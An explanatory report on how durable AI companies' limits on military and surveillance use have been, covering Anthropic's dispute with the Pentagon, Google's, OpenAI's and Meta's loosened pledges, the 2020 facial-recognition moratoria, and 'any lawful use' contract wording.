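# What makes AI companies' limits on military and surveillance use last

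## What a usage red line is and who tries to keep it in place

Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic sell artificial intelligence models, and the cloud computing that runs them, to armies and intelligence agencies as well as to businesses. A model that summarises insurance claims for one customer can summarise intercepted phone calls for another. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), companies have set their own limits because military AI lacks clear institutional rules. They have since deleted some of those limits and reworded others, but a few limits stayed in place when a powerful customer objected.

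A usage red line is a company's stated refusal to let any customer use its technology for a named purpose. One of the two most common examples comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), ruled out two uses by the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). One was mass domestic surveillance, which means collecting or analysing data on the American population at large rather than on individual suspects. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack.

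Amodei's reasons for the two limits differ, which affects how long each could last. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection of principle. He argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Better models, with proper oversight, would remove most of his objection to the weapons.

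Microsoft's red line concerns its cloud. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a September 2025 memo to staff, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and that it applies this principle in every country. His wording covers more people than Anthropic's, which leaves room for lawful foreign intelligence work. In *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, the campaign group Privacy International objects to restrictions like Anthropic's because they treat users outside the United States as acceptable collateral.

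Both red lines matter only where the law permits the use, since a company hardly needs its own rule against what is already a crime. Amodei gave the example that US agencies may buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Governments that dislike company limits therefore ask for "any lawful use" contract terms, which let them use a model for anything the law allows.

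### Where a limit can sit

A company can write a limit into a published principle, a usage policy or a contract, or build it into the technology as a block. The same limit is much stronger in some of these forms than in others, mainly because different people can change it.

A published principle is a public statement of values that the company's leadership can rewrite at any time without customers' agreement. Google rewrote its AI principles in February 2025, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025). A principle may also stay in place but not apply to a particular customer. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude, a document on how the model should think and behave, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that by Anthropic's own account it does not govern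 military deployments.

A usage policy is a company's published set of rules for customers. Unlike a principle, it binds customers, who can lose the service if they break it. The company normally changes it alone. Under Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services, for example, customers must follow the current version, and Microsoft decides at its sole discretion whether to cut off a violator. This freedom lets a company loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them.

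Usage policies can also allow exceptions for governments. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use Claude for weapons targeting, fire control, battlefield management or tracking people without their consent. But it also allows Anthropic to tailor these restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate, so the contract determines which limits apply to those customers. This is how Claude could support operational planning for the Pentagon while the public policy stayed strict.

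Neither side can normally change a contract clause without the other's consent, so OpenAI had to negotiate with the Pentagon to get firmer language on surveillance in their agreement. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), an amendment of 2 March bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The need for consent protects a clause once both sides have signed, but it also lets the customer reject the clause beforehand. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) reports that US regulations restrict agencies from imposing requirements beyond what is customary in the market when they buy ordinary commercial products, but an agency can still decline to buy.

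A technical block is meant to stop the use itself. The developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), or keep the model on its own servers so that nobody can install it in a drone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic put its two limits both in its contract terms and in safeguards inside the Claude models. OpenAI uses a similar combination and keeps full control of what it calls its safety stack.

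Whoever runs the system can change a block, and in a cloud deployment that is the supplier. If the customer holds a copy on its own machines, the supplier has less control because it can no longer update the screening or switch the service off. Governments may also try to compel a change. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry.

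### Three senses of lasting

People who say that a red line "held" may mean that the company's policy still includes it, that the company enforced it against a paying customer, or that the forbidden use did not move to another supplier. In this report, durability covers all three, and an invented case shows how easily one can be true without the others.

Suppose a company called Kestrel sells image-recognition software. Its usage policy forbids customers from putting the software in any weapon that picks and attacks targets by itself. An army buys a licence so it can sort reconnaissance photographs. Two years later, one of its units connects the software to a drone that fires without an operator.

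The wording of Kestrel's policy has not changed, so the red line has lasted in that sense. Anyone who checked only the website would count it a success, even though the drone is in use. Then a Kestrel engineer handling a routine support request realises what the unit has built. The company has to choose between its rule and a large contract, and it ends the licence. The red line has now lasted in enforcement as well.

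The army turns to a rival, Delta, whose terms permit any lawful use, and eight months later the drone flies again with Delta's software. Taking a refused use to a competitor is called displacement. Kestrel's decision gave the people under the drone eight months without it. The decision would have done more for them if Delta had also refused or if its software had been much worse, so displacement is a matter of degree.

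A company can also remove a limit from its policy and still observe it. Kestrel might strike the sentence and still turn the army down when asked, but outsiders could no longer use the policy to hold it to that limit next time.

Displacement is the hardest of these to observe in real cases, partly because the available numbers measure something else. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported in September that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had left Anthropic. That figure counts all the work, most of which Anthropic had been glad to do. It shows that the Pentagon can replace a supplier, but not that anyone now performs mass domestic surveillance with a competitor's model. OpenAI says its contract rules this out.

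People also disagree about how much displacement should count. When another supplier takes over, a refusal does little beyond adding delay and expense if the aim is to protect the people a use would harm, but it still succeeds if the aim is to keep the company from taking part. Much of the argument over company limits comes from people judging them by these different aims.

### Who pushes

Most of the pressure to create or keep red lines comes from employees, investors, campaign groups and journalists. Employees build the systems and sometimes learn how customers use them. In February 2026, more than 100 Google workers wrote to the company's chief scientist to ask for limits like Anthropic's on military use of Google's Gemini models, according to Fortune. Investors can question management and file shareholder proposals, which are requests that all investors vote on at the annual meeting and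 that are usually not binding. Religious investors, such as orders of nuns and church pension funds, have long used these methods to raise ethical objections.

Campaign groups organise the pressure on companies and provide the language for it. Journalists supply facts that companies do not volunteer or do not have. Smith credited The Guardian's sources with information that Microsoft could not get itself, because it had promised not to look inside its customers' files. The Intercept went to court to obtain records of AI companies' military contracts for Biddle's (2026) *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

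The pressure against them comes from government customers, rival suppliers and the revenue at stake with both. The Pentagon buys more technology than any other part of the US government, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) describes how its conditions for winning a contract can become de facto rules for the whole industry. The Pentagon can also punish a company by designating it a supply-chain risk, a finding that it endangers national security, which shuts it out of defence work. Rivals can take the contracts a company refuses, though they do not always want that company to lose. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement two days after Amodei published his refusal, but also used the announcement to oppose the designation of Anthropic. Amodei said a different refusal, cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party, cost several hundred million dollars in revenue.

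People inside a company who object to a use can leave or speak up, responses the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. An employee leaves by resigning, an investor by selling shares. Leaving ends the person's own involvement and may embarrass the company, but an engineer who resigns loses access to information and meetings, and an investor's shares go to a buyer who may not object to the use. People who speak up through a letter, an internal complaint or a vote keep their access or shares, but they depend on somebody listening. Employees who speak up also risk being fired. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reported that Microsoft fired five employees in connection with protests over its work for the Israeli military. Management has more reason to listen to people who could credibly leave.

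### The human rights vocabulary

Outside groups often phrase their demands in the language of the UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The 31 principles give states a duty to protect people from abuse by businesses, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, and call for remedies when abuse occurs. They create no new obligations in international law, so nobody can sue a company merely for ignoring them.

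The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights appeal to campaigners because, under Principle 11, a company's responsibility to respect human rights goes beyond compliance with national law. This directly counters the "any lawful use" standard. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, praised Anthropic's refusal but urged the company to adopt the Guiding Principles, arguing that a chief executive's convictions are no substitute for a policy the institution must follow.

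The Guiding Principles call for human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a company assesses the harm that its business does or might do, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and reports to the public. A human rights impact assessment is a single formal study within that process, of one product, contract or company. The principles call for assessments before a new activity or relationship and again at intervals, and for consultation with the people whom the work may harm. Consultation is difficult for a military cloud contract, because those people may live under the customer's occupation or fire, and the customer's secrecy rules may keep them from knowing that the contract exists. Where direct consultation is impossible, the principles suggest consulting independent experts and human rights defenders instead.

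Companies also find guidance here on a choice much like their employees'. Under Principle 19, a company with a harmful customer should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the customer does, and look for ways to gain more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. A company that stays must be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm.

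Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* presents the company's contract terms, due diligence and periodic impact assessments as parts of one programme in line with the Guiding Principles. Outside experts usually carry out the assessments.

A red line rules out a use in advance, whereas a promise of due diligence commits a company only to a procedure and leaves it free to decide the outcome. Google replaced red lines with due diligence when it revised its principles in 2025. The old principles listed technologies that Google would not design or deploy, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google now promises due diligence instead, and mentions human rights and international law as standards to respect alongside what users want and social responsibility. The NYU Stern center called this reference to human rights almost meaningless.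 That is harsh on due diligence in general, which can turn up facts that a ban would not, but it is a fair criticism of Google's revision, which kept the language of human rights and dropped the commitment to refuse.

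## How companies have withdrawn or loosened their pledges

### Google's list of refusals

Google published both versions of its AI principles, so anyone can compare them. The first came out on 7 June 2018. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that it followed months of internal argument over Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-footage analysis contract that thousands of employees had petitioned Google to cancel.

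Google began with seven objectives for its AI work and said it would go ahead with a project only where the likely benefits substantially exceeded the risks. Then, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", it named four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
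- surveillance tools that breach internationally accepted norms
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

The list allowed some military work. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The entry on overall harm also let Google proceed if it thought the benefits substantially outweighed the harm. But the list excluded weapons and some surveillance regardless of how their benefits compared with their risks.

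Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025, just under six years and eight months later. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI lab, DeepMind, announced three "core tenets" to replace it. The new commitment is to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Human rights are now one consideration among several in that process, as the previous section explained.

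Google's new text reuses its phrase on international law and human rights from the 2018 list, where it described technologies that Google refused to build. The text also keeps the weighing of benefits against risks, but without the list, that weighing could be used to approve any technology.

Manyika and Hassabis gave their reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research subject into something billions of people use, and that bodies such as the G7 had since published common frameworks for it. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win, and said that like-minded companies and governments should build AI that "supports national security".

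This is a reasonable argument for doing defence work but a much weaker one for dropping these particular entries, because the 2018 principles already allowed most defence work, and a democracy that respects human rights should have little need for surveillance that violates international norms. Google's post did not address this point. It presented the change as the third item in a summary of the company's annual responsibility report, after one on its safety framework, and mentioned neither weapons nor the list being removed, so readers had to know the old version to notice what was missing. A year later, Google (2026) reported that the revised principles still guided its work.

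### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI's change to its written policy was smaller, and the company did not announce it. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new policy told customers not to use the service to harm themselves or others. It gave "develop or use weapons" as an example but no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept reported the change two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). According to Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, hardly anyone had noticed before then.

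OpenAI gave two reasons for changing its policy. Its spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted a clearer, more readable policy with universal principles that were easy to remember. He later added by email that it also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the fuller statement that Army Technology quoted, OpenAI said it was "already working with DARPA" and that it had been unclear whether the old ban allowed this. The work therefore seems to have started under a rule that arguably forbade it, and OpenAI changed the rule afterward.

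Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on such risks, told The Intercept that the new policy put flexibility and compliance with the law ahead of safety. A great deal of warfare is lawful, so a policy that only requires compliance with the law would permit it. The same problem came up two years later in the argument over "any lawful use" terms. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, objected to the word "weapons". If only weapons are off limits, OpenAI can support the command systems that direct them and still say it has nothing to do with weapons.

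OpenAI has a partial defence, because the old ban, read literally, ruled out even helping an army with its procurement forms. The company also probably wasn't enforcing it. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would apply the ban to the Pentagon, and the outlet's review of custom chatbots suggested that US military staff were already using the technology for paperwork. In the terms of the previous section, the red line may have failed in enforcement before it failed in words. The deletion still mattered, because afterwards nobody could ask OpenAI to start enforcing the ban. Felix declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use.

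### Meta's exception

Meta kept the wording of its ban on military use and espionage but changed who it applies to. Its Llama models are free to download, but users must accept a usage policy. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, released with the model in July 2023, prohibited uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, announced that the company was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Deccan Herald described this as an exception to the policy.

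Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, gave patriotic and commercial reasons for allowing military use of Meta's AI. Meta, as an American company, wanted to support the security of the United States and its allies. He also expected a single open model to become the world's standard, as the Linux operating system had in its field, and said China and others were racing to supply it. His examples of military use included summarising aircraft maintenance documents and Scale AI's work on planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

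Suchman's objection to OpenAI applies more to that last example than to anything OpenAI had described. Identifying where an adversary is vulnerable is part of attacking it, even if the model never controls a weapon. Clegg answered such worries by placing responsibility on the countries that use AI for national security, which he said must do so ethically and in line with international law.

Meta then extended the exception to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that it would also cover France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. He said the company would consider further countries in consultation with the US government.

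Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for a model released five months after Clegg's announcement, still prohibits military and warfare uses, with no exception for the United States or anyone else. The policy does not reflect Meta's practice, which is to refuse only the militaries it has not approved. Meta has few means of stopping those militaries, because they can run a downloaded copy on their own machines. Kaplan presented the ability to run Llama this way as a selling point for approved governments, which can adapt it with their own secret data and install it on devices in the field.

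### The facial-recognition pledges of June 2020

In June 2020, before any of these reversals, three companies made similar promises about facial recognition within four days. Police in Minneapolis had killed George Floyd the month before, and the protests that followed drew attention to the tools that companies sold to police. IBM was first, on 8 June. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and opposed the use of any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020).

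Amazon followed on 10 June with a one-year moratorium on police use of the facial-recognition technology in Rekognition, its image-analysis service. A day later, Microsoft's Brad Smith promised that the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Microsoft had wanted such a law since 2018 (The Next Web, 2020, *Microsoft's pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules*).

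Congress had still not passed the law in September 2026, when members were only reintroducing a bill to require explicit authorisation for federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Meanwhile, the three promises have fared differently.

Amazon's moratorium on police use of its facial-recognition technology is still in force, but it is narrower than the one the company announced. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's service terms. The copy of 24 June 2020 did not mention the moratorium. By 26 June the terms included it, but only for police use "in connection with criminal investigations", a limit that was not in the announcement. The broader version seems never to have reached the terms that bind customers. The trade publication Biometric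 Update noted that Amazon made the moratorium indefinite in May 2021 and that a spokesperson declined to elaborate.

Under the terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had in force in May 2026, the moratorium covers only the use of face comparison by "police departments" in criminal investigations, with an exemption for missing persons. A separate clause sets conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must make any decision that affects someone's civil liberties, and the agency must publicly disclose its use of the technology. AWS offers an FBI statement as a model for that disclosure. These conditions would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every agency that investigates crime, so Amazon apparently does not count federal agencies as police departments.

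This matters because the FBI is a customer. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found the bureau's use of Rekognition in a Justice Department inventory, which described a project to find nudity, weapons and explosives in lawfully acquired images and did not mention faces. Amazon told Computer Weekly that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces and that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach. That may well be true, but when the publication asked whether the moratorium covers federal agencies, Amazon replied with a statement about "police departments". Separately, former employee Charles Forrest has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police. Amazon denies that police use its face comparison, according to Biometric Update.

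By their wording, neither the moratorium nor AWS's conditions on human review and disclosure would apply to an army, because it is neither a police department nor an agency whose main job is criminal investigation. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* summarises leaked documents, which The Guardian reported in November 2026, about an Israeli military department that sent the photographs to an Amazon data centre in early 2024. AWS said it could not see what customers do on its systems.

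The documents do not establish that Rekognition led to anyone's arrest, or what accuracy settings the army used. *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool* (Truzman, 2026), written for the pro-Israel media monitor HonestReporting, criticised the newspaper for not explaining what the tool can and cannot do. Even on the most cautious reading, though, the army's use was much closer to mass surveillance than an ordinary police search is, and the 2020 pledge never covered it. *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026) reports on an employee petition asking Amazon to stop such sales to Israel.

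Microsoft's promise has held up better. Its 2025 code of conduct for AI services prohibits facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". The ban doesn't cover federal agencies, whereas Smith's phrase "police departments" was ambiguous about them. In other respects the code goes further than the promise. It also covers contractors working on a police department's behalf, and it prohibits any police force in the world from running live facial recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras in uncontrolled settings. Biometric Update reported that Microsoft had turned down a Californian police department that wanted to do this, which is some evidence of enforcement.

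IBM's promise is the hardest to check. A company that stops selling a product does not need customer terms for it, so outsiders have no document to reread each year. The words "general purpose" also leave open whether IBM would build a custom facial-recognition system for one client.

### Five routes out of a red line

| Company | From pledge to change | Route | Who announced the change | How outsiders learned of it |
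|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | June 2018 to February 2025 | Deletion, with a process in place of the ban | Manyika and Hassabis, in a blog post | The post, read against the 2018 text |
| OpenAI | In force by 2023, changed January 2024 | Deletion and a narrower definition | Nobody | The Intercept noticed after two days |
| Meta | July 2023 to November 2024 | Exception, partly through partners | Clegg, in a blog post | The announcement |
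| Amazon | 16 days in June 2020 | Narrower definition | Nobody | Computer Weekly compared archived terms, more than three years later |
| Microsoft | June 2020 to 2025 | Slightly narrower on federal agencies, wider elsewhere | The company, in its code | The published code |

The ways companies withdraw or loosen pledges differ most in how easily an outsider can spot them. When a company deletes a pledge, a journalist who happens to compare the old and new versions can find the change quickly. When a company narrows a definition, the change is easier to miss because the promise remains under the same name, and the company can truthfully deny having relaxed it. Amazon's spokesperson did so when Computer Weekly asked about the FBI, calling the suggestion "false".

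An exception leaves the published rule unchanged for everyone else. To its credit, Meta announced its exception, but a company can also write one into a government contract that the public never sees. Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to do this for certain government customers, as the previous section described.

An AI company that limits how its model is used but sells it through a contractor may know less than the contractor does about the final use. Meta named more than a dozen firms that would bring Llama to US agencies, among them Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. In the same month, Anthropic opened Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic also relied on contractors. AI companies have an ordinary reason to sell this way, because contractors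 already have the security clearances and purchasing arrangements. Suchman and Sarah Myers West, who directs the AI Now Institute, made the related point that Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's tools, is also a major defence contractor.

Replacing a ban with a process, as Google did, makes violations hardest for outsiders to prove. They can show that a company has broken a promise not to build weapons, but it is much harder to show that its due diligence was inadequate when the company does not publish it.

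None of the companies said they had consulted independent outsiders before loosening a limit. Google came closest to promising that it would when it committed in 2018 to "internal and external engagement" as its approach changed. Its 2025 announcement cited other organisations' frameworks but did not mention discussing the deletion with anyone. The only outside party Meta named as having a say was the US government, on adding countries.

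### Why the changes came when they did

Competition is the most obvious explanation, but the order of events only partly supports it. OpenAI changed its position in January 2024, Meta and Anthropic in November, and Google in February 2025. By then Google's main rivals had already opened their models to defence customers, and Google gave global competition as one of its reasons. Meta had OpenAI's example. But competition among AI developers cannot explain OpenAI's change, because OpenAI went first. It also cannot explain why Amazon narrowed its moratorium within sixteen days, when both of its rivals had just announced limits of their own.

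A growing market better explains OpenAI's change. By late 2023 the Pentagon was openly interested in language models. In a speech that November, its deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, called AI a key part of the department's approach, though she said most products were not yet mature enough to meet its ethical principles. OpenAI had a project with the Pentagon's research agency and a rule that seemed to forbid it. But a growing market would make a change likely at almost any time. Google had a military customer in 2018, gave up the chance of weapons work anyway, and kept its list for more than six years while the market grew.

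A change of government can't be the general cause, because some companies loosened their pledges before it. OpenAI acted a year before Donald Trump returned to office. Meta made its announcement the day before he won the election, and Clegg cited an international declaration on responsible military AI that the Biden administration had promoted. Kaplan made nearly the same case ten months later while endorsing Trump's AI plan. Google is the exception, having deleted its list fifteen days after the inauguration. The new administration may have influenced that decision, but so may the earlier moves by Google's rivals, and the dates alone can't show which mattered.

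The departure of the employees who won the pledges does not explain well why companies dropped them. This explanation could apply only to Google, since neither OpenAI's ban nor Meta's is known to have come from a staff campaign. Dozens of the Maven protesters resigned in May 2018, before Google had published the pledges that their protest helped to produce, and those pledges lasted for years without them. Some Google workers also still wanted limits, and more than 100 asked for new military ones in February 2026.

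The dates fit another pattern better, though there are too few cases to prove it. OpenAI and Meta wrote broad bans into their standard terms before they had much military business, and both loosened them within about a year and a half of Llama 2's release, once there was a customer to lose. Google, Amazon and Microsoft made their promises in public, under pressure, about customers they already had or could easily have had, and those promises lasted longer. The two that still stand are narrow. Each keeps one technology from one kind of customer, so it costs little to keep. Google's promise covered every AI product the company might ever build, and it became more expensive to keep as AI spread through the business.

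## Contract wording and the power to check and stop a use

In January 2026 the Pentagon made "any lawful use" its standard condition for buying AI. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January that called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (text reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*). He gave officials 180 days to write the new language into every contract for AI services. Companies had mostly written their own limits until then, but now each had to decide whether to sign the Pentagon's wording.

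A promise to obey the law adds little to a contract with a government, because the law already binds it. In practice, the promise rules out stricter limits. Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which does not ban them. According to the Department of Defense's summary, designers must allow commanders "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither this version nor the previous one makes clear which level is appropriate or who decides.

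The government can also change what is lawful during the contract. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Just Security described the update as still pending in July. The memorandum also forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but this does not restrict lawful surveillance. A supplier that signs "any lawful use" terms agrees in advance to any use that Congress, the president and the Pentagon later permit.

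### What each company's terms forbid

Anthropic asked for prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans that would apply even where the law allowed the use. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon was discussing a new deployment of Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told the company to drop every restriction. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but held out over these two. Anthropic's rules for military work were already looser than its commercial ones, and permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

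A flat ban of this kind doesn't change when the law does, and neither side can alter it alone. But a qualifier can still make it ineffective. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, relies partly on private sources and reports that the Pentagon offered to ensure human oversight and keep the ability to override or disable the system, but only "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought that phrase would let the Pentagon excuse itself from those commitments. In February, Anthropic said the latest draft had made "virtually no progress" on either limit, Fortune (2026) reported.

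The two sides also argued about who could lift a ban. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He called this an approval role in military operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage limits. Still, Michael had a point, because if the military can get an exception only by calling the supplier, the supplier decides that case, perhaps during an operation.

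OpenAI signed on 27 February. Its agreement opens by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the permission that Anthropic had refused. Most of the other clauses refer back to the law. OpenAI's published text rules out independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause forbids nothing where no such rule exists. The same condition applies to other "high-stakes decisions". Another sentence cites Directive 3000.09, including its date of 25 January 2023, on the testing that autonomous systems must pass.

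OpenAI maintains that these references hold the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing, even if the rules later change. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes that they do not. The published text has no explicit "freezing clause", which lawyers use to fix the law at a certain date. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to comply with applicable statutes, and the Supreme Court read this as a duty to follow later statutes too.

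Some of the other precedents Howard and Versweyveld cite are less relevant, because they concern laws that later forbade what a contract had allowed, while the fear about OpenAI's contract is that the Pentagon will later permit more. Those precedents would not stop a department from promising to stay stricter than the law, but the contract has to include that promise. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, whom they quote, could find only a duty to follow the law and the department's own policy, which the department can rewrite whenever it likes.

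OpenAI got firmer wording on surveillance after it signed. The February text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and only to the extent that the legal authorities it listed already did. The amendment of 2 March bars deliberate "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data that the Pentagon buys commercially. Agencies may lawfully buy and analyse such data, so this clause forbids something the law allows, and the Pentagon cannot remove it alone. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using the service.

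Google's agreement, from late April, is the hardest to judge because its full terms are classified. The public account comes from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The agreement reportedly permits "any lawful government purpose". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes a clause about two uses, mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons. In it, the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" these purposes "without appropriate human oversight and control".

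"Should not" reads more like advice than a prohibition, and the last phrase seems to qualify both uses, which would allow mass surveillance with a supervisor. Another clause denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). If the reported wording is accurate, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and one of many employees who objected, was right to call the text "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

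xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted "any lawful" terms of some kind by early May, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic was the only holdout.

### Profiling a city

Suppose a Pentagon agency buys a year of phone location records for an American city of 400,000 people. A data broker sells them openly, so the agency needs no warrant. The agency then asks an AI model to work out where each resident lives, works, worships and sees a doctor, and who spends time with whom.

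If the contract allows "any lawful use" with no further limits, the agency can go ahead. The purchase and the analysis are both legal, so the supplier has no grounds to object.

Anthropic at least meant its ban to stop the project. Amodei had used almost exactly this case to explain why current law was not enough. But a government lawyer could argue that the words "mass surveillance" do not cover it, because the surveillance ended when the broker collected the data. The case is probably not just hypothetical. According to thezvi, the Pentagon was ready to compromise on much else in the final talks but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans.

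OpenAI's February wording would probably have allowed the profile, because it did not restrict analysis that the listed authorities permit. The March amendment forbids it on any ordinary reading. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, welcomed the change but showed how a hostile government lawyer might get around it. The clause cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, where "surveillance" has a technical meaning that covers intercepting communications but not studying purchased records. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest activity that continues over time, so the lawyer could argue that a single query for everyone near a certain street on 2 March is neither, and that the agency could run as many such queries as it liked.

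Carson's imaginary lawyer has a weak case, because the clause mentions the "use" of commercially acquired data, and that wording would have almost no effect if using such data never fell under the clause. A judge would probably notice that. But a judge would consider the question only if OpenAI learned of the queries and chose to sue its customer.

Under Google's reported terms, the agency could assign an analyst to review the profiles and call that appropriate human oversight. If Google disagreed, it would have no right to veto the work.

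All of these texts would allow the project if the city were in another country. Google's clause covers only "domestic" surveillance, OpenAI's covers only "U.S. persons and nationals", and Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence.

### Whether the two bans are too vague

Benjamin Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column for the national security site Lawfare, supported Anthropic's lawsuit and credited the company for drawing lines at all, but he thought neither line was clear. Governments have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Anthropic objects only to deploying today's models in fully autonomous weapons and is willing to help with research on them. As far as Wittes could tell, the military has no such weapon that it wants Claude to run, so the ban may cover no real case at present. He also asked whether the ban would apply to missile and drone defence, in which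 machines shoot at machines but falling debris regularly kills people.

Human control does not remove the danger of a model's mistakes either. *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026) cites CNN's reporting that the US military nearly targeted a Chinese military ship because of an inaccurate, AI-generated intelligence report. A model that only writes reports does not meet any definition of an autonomous weapon.

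Wittes considered the surveillance ban the bigger problem because it would presumably block work the Pentagon wants to do now. "Mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. It can include lawful practices, such as using cameras to match the face of everyone at the Pentagon's door against a list of terrorists, and unlawful ones, such as intercepting Americans' calls in bulk without warrants. A ban on only the unlawful practices would duplicate the Pentagon's own position, so Anthropic must mean to exclude some lawful surveillance, but it had not explained which.

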